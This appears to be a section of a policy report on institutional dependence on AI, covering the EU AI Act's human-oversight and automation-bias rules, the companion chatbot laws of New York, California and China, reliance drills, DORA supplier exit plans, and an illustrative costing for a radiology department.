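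Officials can also keep formal authority over a decision after losing the means to make it. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) distinguishes forming a judgment from authorising it. Suppose an analyst finds that a new benefit rule will save money as long as unemployment stays below 6%. An AI system summarises the analysis, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and the condition about unemployment is lost along the way. The minister then approves the rule without seeing the condition, although nobody made an obvious mistake. The paper offers a theory without data. Ministries lost such details long before AI, but AI produces summaries faster and in greater numbers, and each reads as if it were complete.

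Societies already can't do without electricity, and few people see this as a loss of self-government. Being unable to stop using a technology is tolerable when people can still repair it, replace its suppliers and decide what to use it for. The ability to stop using AI altogether is therefore probably too strict a standard for most institutions. But unlike an electricity grid, AI can be used to decide people's claims for benefits, and its failures can be harder to notice. The benefits office would meet a more reasonable standard if it could replace its software within the notice its supplier gives, and if its officials could still recognise a claim that the software had wrongly refused.

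## Laws and practices for governing dependence

The benefits office could meet that standard voluntarily, but preparing for a withdrawal costs money every year and helps only if one happens. Laws and workplace routines can make organisations prepare anyway. They act on the judgment of an AI system's users, the design of the product, the skills an organisation keeps, or the supplier. So far legislators have concentrated on judgment and design, and financial regulators on suppliers, while skills have received the least attention.

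### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or assesses benefit claims, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output.

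The AI Act appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias arises at the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and has organisational as well as technical causes. Yet only the provider has a duty to make people aware of it. Deployers must assign oversight to competent people, but that duty would not stop a deployer from giving each of them 300 files a day to review.

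The duty is also hard to enforce. If a recruiter rejects an applicant whom the software ranked low, nobody will learn whether the applicant would have done the job well, so nobody can show that the recruiter was wrong to follow the software. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that will flesh out the Act to refer to current research on the bias. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) mentions that such standards could include requirements for overseers' skills and a maximum duration for oversight tasks.

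The Act offers less protection against loss of skill. Laux and Ruschemeier recount that, during drafting, the European Parliament warned that people who work with AI can "miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills". The final recitals, which explain the Act's purposes, no longer contain that warning.

Awareness of automation bias doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training. All of them could consult ChatGPT's suggestions on six cases, but for half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, diagnostic accuracy averaged 73.3% for those doctors and 84.9% for the others. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, accuracy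 on them was about 23 points lower. The training may still have helped, since there was no untrained group for comparison. There was also no group working without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may reflect good advice helping one group rather than bad advice misleading the other.

For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the Act requires more than awareness. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A second person helps most if they examine the evidence before learning what the system and the first person concluded.

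### A later start for the oversight rules

Article 14 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed this to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. So as of December 2026, no organisation in the EU has to comply with Article 14.

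Some high-risk AI systems may not have to comply with the EU AI Act until long after its rules for them start. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic that buys diagnostic software in 2027 could use it for years outside the rules. How long such exemptions last will depend largely on whether regulators treat retraining a model as a significant change. The Commission can also limit Article 14, which requires human oversight, for products whose own safety laws already give equal protection.

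Staff training is already compulsory, but the July regulation weakened the requirement. From February 2025, providers and deployers had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level of it. The stated reason for the change is the burden on smaller firms.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

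Ben Green thinks rules like Article 14 can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. Green also argued that the policies legitimise flawed algorithms, because a government can answer criticism by pointing to the person in charge.

Suppose the benefits office's software wrongly refuses 500 of 10,000 claims, and the ministry answers critics by saying that an official reviews every refusal. If the official has two minutes per file and corrects only one wrong refusal in 50, 490 people still lose their benefits. The review makes the software look safer than it is, and the official is likely to get the blame. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* notes that oversight under the AI Act is also meant to build trust and encourage adoption, which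 makes ineffective oversight more dangerous.

Green wants to replace this with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the justification was approved.

One reply is that people oversee badly when conditions are bad. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants rejected many more wrong answers when they received payment and immediate feedback. Green's proposal allows for this, since an agency that created such conditions could present the results as evidence. Another reply is that officials do more than catch errors. They can listen to a claimant whose situation the form didn't cover, and citizens can hold them to account. That is a good reason to keep officials,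 but it doesn't entitle a ministry to claim that they make the software accurate.

The proposal does not fully cover long-term dependence, because approval comes before adoption and the ability to oversee can fade afterwards. The agency would have to produce the evidence again every year or so for its approval to remain meaningful. Public review also suits government better than business, since a private insurer, for example, has no electorate to consult.

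Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system. If regulators interpreted "effectively" as requiring measured results, they would answer much of Green's objection without a new law.

### Companion chatbots

Three jurisdictions have written rules on the design of chatbots that people talk to for company. New York's law on AI companions took effect first, and California's SB 243 followed two months later. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on human-like AI services in December 2025, and China announced rules in 2026.

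| | New York | California (SB 243) | China (December 2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Draft only |
| Reminders | At the start and every three hours, that the user is not talking to a human | Every three hours for known minors, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | After two hours of continuous use, to pause |
| Suicide and self-harm | Detect signs and refer the user to crisis services | Maintain and publish a protocol; annual reports from July 2027 | A human takes over the conversation |
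| Dependence itself | No duty | No duty | Assess it, warn of it and intervene; never design for it |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Government regulators |

The two American laws address deception and emergencies. They may reduce dependence indirectly, but a company can comply with both while its customers withdraw from their friends. An earlier version of SB 243 addressed dependence more directly by requiring companies to prevent unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep chatting. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

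Timed reminders also fit poorly with what researchers know about heavy users. The young Americans who told Milton and colleagues that they were dependent used chatbots more often than the others, but not for longer at a time. A man who talks to a companion chatbot for 40 minutes every night for two years would never see a three-hour reminder. In New York he would see the notice at the start, but he probably already knows he isn't talking to a human.

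The Chinese draft addresses dependence directly. It would prohibit companies from designing a service to replace social contact or induce addiction, and require them to give notice before they take a service down. The notice requirement would matter to people attached to a particular model, such as GPT-4o, whose users had only 15 days' notice.

To assess dependence, the company has to monitor intimate conversations, and it will often be wrong. Suppose 1,500 users in a million are emotionally dependent, which is roughly OpenAI's estimate of the share of ChatGPT users with heightened attachment. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 11,300 people, of whom only one in eight would be dependent. It might be acceptable to ask everyone flagged a gentle question, but not to lock them out.

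None of these rules has good evidence behind it yet. California's annual reports will count referrals to crisis services but won't measure whether users see their friends. A regulator could learn more by having companies randomly vary the timing of reminders, then ask users about their lives some months later. A developer could test its own rules for model behaviour in a similar way.

### Drills, unaided practice and staffing

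A reliance drill is a planned test of whether staff notice that an AI system is wrong or working badly. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* proposed the name in 2024 and used healthcare as its example. Airport security has long used an equivalent, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and shows the screener immediately afterwards whether they caught each one.

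Drills measure people's ability to catch errors, which Article 14 relies on untested. The planted errors have to call for different kinds of checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in a chatbot's replies, using tasks in which people could judge the information from their own knowledge, from a text in front of them, or by searching elsewhere. An employer who planted only errors that staff could catch from their own knowledge would never find out that they had stopped opening the file. Drills should also include correct answers, because otherwise staff could do best by rejecting everything.

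Some drills should simulate a system that is degraded instead of one that gives wrong answers. The software might become very slow, stop covering one type of case or go down altogether. Staff then have to decide when to stop waiting for it, which is a different skill from spotting a mistake.

A planted error would do harm if it reached a real patient or claimant, so an employer needs to use old cases or have a reliable way to intercept the result. Staff should know that drills take place, but not when. If managers use the scores for discipline, staff will focus on recognising drills. Nobody has yet shown that reliance drills keep people alert to AI errors for years. The best support is indirect and comes from a study by Shaw and Nave, which gave participants immediate feedback similar to what a screener gets.

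Unaided practice maintains people's ability to do the work themselves. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allow, but left the amount to the airlines. Medicine has some binding minimums, such as the US requirement that doctors who interpret mammograms read at least 960 examinations every two years. That rule predates modern AI and doesn't distinguish between readings with and without software, so a doctor could meet it while using software for every reading.

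Teachers can address dependence on AI early in training. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's limits and then worked on diagnoses in an application with a built-in chatbot. Students at that stage have little diagnostic skill to lose, but they are forming habits that could last for decades.

Training staff to work without AI achieves little if their employer then cuts their jobs. Yet hardly any laws require organisations that adopt AI to keep enough people who can work without it, including cover for holidays and resignations.

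### Critical technology suppliers in finance

Financial regulation has the most developed rules on dependence, although it doesn't single out AI. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, banks, insurers and other financial firms must have and test an exit plan for every IT service that supports a critical or important function. Before signing a contract, they must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and how much they already buy from it.

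DORA also deals with a risk that no single firm can see. If 30 banks each plan to move from one supplier to the same rival, each plan may look sound on its own, but a rival that can take on only five banks a month would need six months to take them all. European supervisors therefore designate some suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud is partly covered, since supervisors can examine how resilient Amazon's service is, but they have much less influence over how Anthropic changes the model.

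In the UK, the Bank of England and other regulators have had similar rules for critical suppliers since 1 January 2025. Designated suppliers must test how they would cope with severe disruption and report major incidents. But the rules bind only suppliers that the Treasury has designated, and by January 2026 it had designated none. The House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the delay. Under separate rules, British banks must plan how they would exit important outsourcing contracts, including suddenly after a supplier fails.

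These rules are recent and have had only a mild test, the brief withdrawal of Claude Fable 5. No leading AI supplier has yet disappeared from the financial system for long. The Pentagon's exit from Claude suggests that a deadline can force a large organisation to find alternatives. But a firm can satisfy an exit rule by moving to another AI supplier, so DORA would protect a bank much better from losing one model than from gradually losing everyone who could assess a loan without a model.

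### The American bills and what companies disclose

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals on the most capable AI models, but none had become law. Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None of the provisions that Transformer describes concerns dependence on AI.

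The bills could still affect organisations that depend on AI. A regulator that can block a model might have good reason to withdraw one that thousands of hospitals use, and those hospitals would need a fallback. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. This liability would do little for an office whose staff had forgotten how to do their jobs, because the model would have done what they asked.

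Few large companies mention the problem when no law requires them to. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. Six of the top 100 acknowledged "overreliance and unsafe use" as a risk, while 41 acknowledged discrimination. An estimated 1.5% of the largest 1,000 acknowledge overreliance and unsafe use (95% confidence interval 0.6% to 5.5%). Among top-100 companies in the sectors that experts considered extremely vulnerable to overreliance, only 13% acknowledged it.

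Even fewer companies may have meant dependence, because the category also covers misplaced trust in emergencies. Four of the 100 acknowledged a separate category, loss of human agency, which includes becoming less able to think for oneself. However, a company can manage a risk without announcing it. Seventy-one of the 100 reported some measure against AI risks, but they rarely linked it to a particular risk. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed when the researchers drew it.

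Saeri and colleagues propose that companies report on a few common risks, plus others chosen according to their sector and role in AI. They cite evidence that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after reporting became compulsory. Dependence has no unit like a tonne of carbon dioxide, but a company could report what share of planted errors its staff caught and how long its last test of working without the system took.

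### A plan for one hospital department

Suppose a hospital's radiology department wants to adopt software that marks possible findings on scans. The figures here are invented to illustrate its decision. The department's 12 radiologists read 60,000 scans a year. The software would cut the time per scan from eight minutes to six, saving 2,000 hours a year, worth €240,000 at €120 an hour. As of December 2026, the AI Act requires the department to do little beyond supporting staff training.

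Radiologists spend 30 seconds noting what they see on each of the 12,000 urgent scans before the software's marks appear. This step is hard to skip if the software shows its marks only after they save the note.

**Drills.** Each radiologist gets ten archived scans a month, mixed into the normal reading list, for which the hospital already knows the correct reading. The department alters the software's output on five of them, for example by removing a mark or adding a false one, and leaves a correct output on the other five. Radiologists learn the answer as soon as they sign off, and the system deletes the report. With only five planted errors in more than 400 scans a month, staff can't rely on general suspicion to catch them.

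**Unaided cases.** Radiologists read 6,000 of the 48,000 routine scans, or 500 per radiologist, without the software. It then checks their readings, so patients still benefit from it. The 500 is close to the 480 a year that the American rule on mammograms implies. No study has established how many unaided readings are enough.

To maintain a fallback, the department turns the software off for half a day twice a year and reads urgent scans first during that time. It also pays the supplier to give six months' notice before withdrawing the software and to warn it before each update, so that staff can rerun the department's archived scans on the new version.

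| Measure | Hours a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| First impressions | 100 | €12,000 |
| Drills, including preparation | 200 | €24,000 |
| Unaided cases, including the software's check | 300 | €36,000 |
| Two half-days without the software | 40 | €4,800 |
| Quarterly review of results | 60 | €7,200 |
| Supplier's notice and update terms | None | €16,000 |
| Total | 700 | €100,000 |

If the licence costs €80,000, the department is still €60,000 a year ahead. If the software saved only one minute per scan, the same plan would leave the department about €50,000 behind, and the hospital should buy the software only if it expected better diagnoses. A business case that leaves out these measures will make the purchase look better than it is.

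#### Staffing for an outage

The fallback works only if the hospital doesn't use the saved time to cut jobs. Assuming 250 working days a year, radiologists spent a combined 32 hours a day reading 240 scans before the software arrived. If the hospital cuts that to the 24 hours needed with the software, radiologists can read only 180 scans a day during an outage, and 60 patients a day join a queue. If the radiologists have also slowed to ten minutes per unaided scan, the queue grows by 96 patients a day.

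The department therefore keeps all its radiologists. The measures leave 1,300 of their hours free each year, which go to work that can wait, such as teaching and research. In an outage everyone returns to reading scans, and at eight minutes a scan no queue forms. This is the most expensive choice in the plan because the hospital gives up €156,000 in possible staff savings, though it gets the teaching and research in return.

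#### When to scale back

Suppose that in a trial before the launch the radiologists catch 80% of planted errors. The department sets its trigger at 70%, which means 126 or fewer of the 180 errors it plants each quarter. If their true rate stayed at 80%, chance alone would set off the trigger less than once in 1,000 quarters. If it fell to 65%, one quarter would reveal this about nine times in ten. (Both figures assume that the errors are about equally hard to spot and that radiologists catch or miss each one independently.)

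The unaided cases then help identify the cause. If radiologists still read well alone but miss planted errors, they are probably accepting the software's output too quickly, and shorter reading sessions might help. If their unaided readings have got worse too, they are losing skill, and the department raises the share of unaided scans from 10% to 30% for the next quarter, which costs €18,000.

If the catch rate is still 70% or lower a quarter later, radiologists see the software's marks only after they have written their own report on every scan. This costs €81,000 a quarter more than the original plan, which exceeds the €60,000 a quarter the software saves. The department would then be using the software only as a second opinion, and should keep it only if it finds enough that the radiologists miss.

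It has to agree on these steps before the launch. By the time the trigger is reached, the software will probably seem to perform better than the staff, and a manager with a long queue of patients will find it hard to justify having staff do more reading without it.

A department with three radiologists can't copy the plan unchanged because it would plant only 45 errors a quarter. That leaves a margin of error of about 12 points either way, which is too wide to distinguish a real decline from chance variation. Several small hospitals could share archived scans and pool their results. Larger groups could also test how much unaided practice radiologists need by randomly assigning some to read 5% of their scans unaided and others 15%, then comparing how well they read alone two years later.
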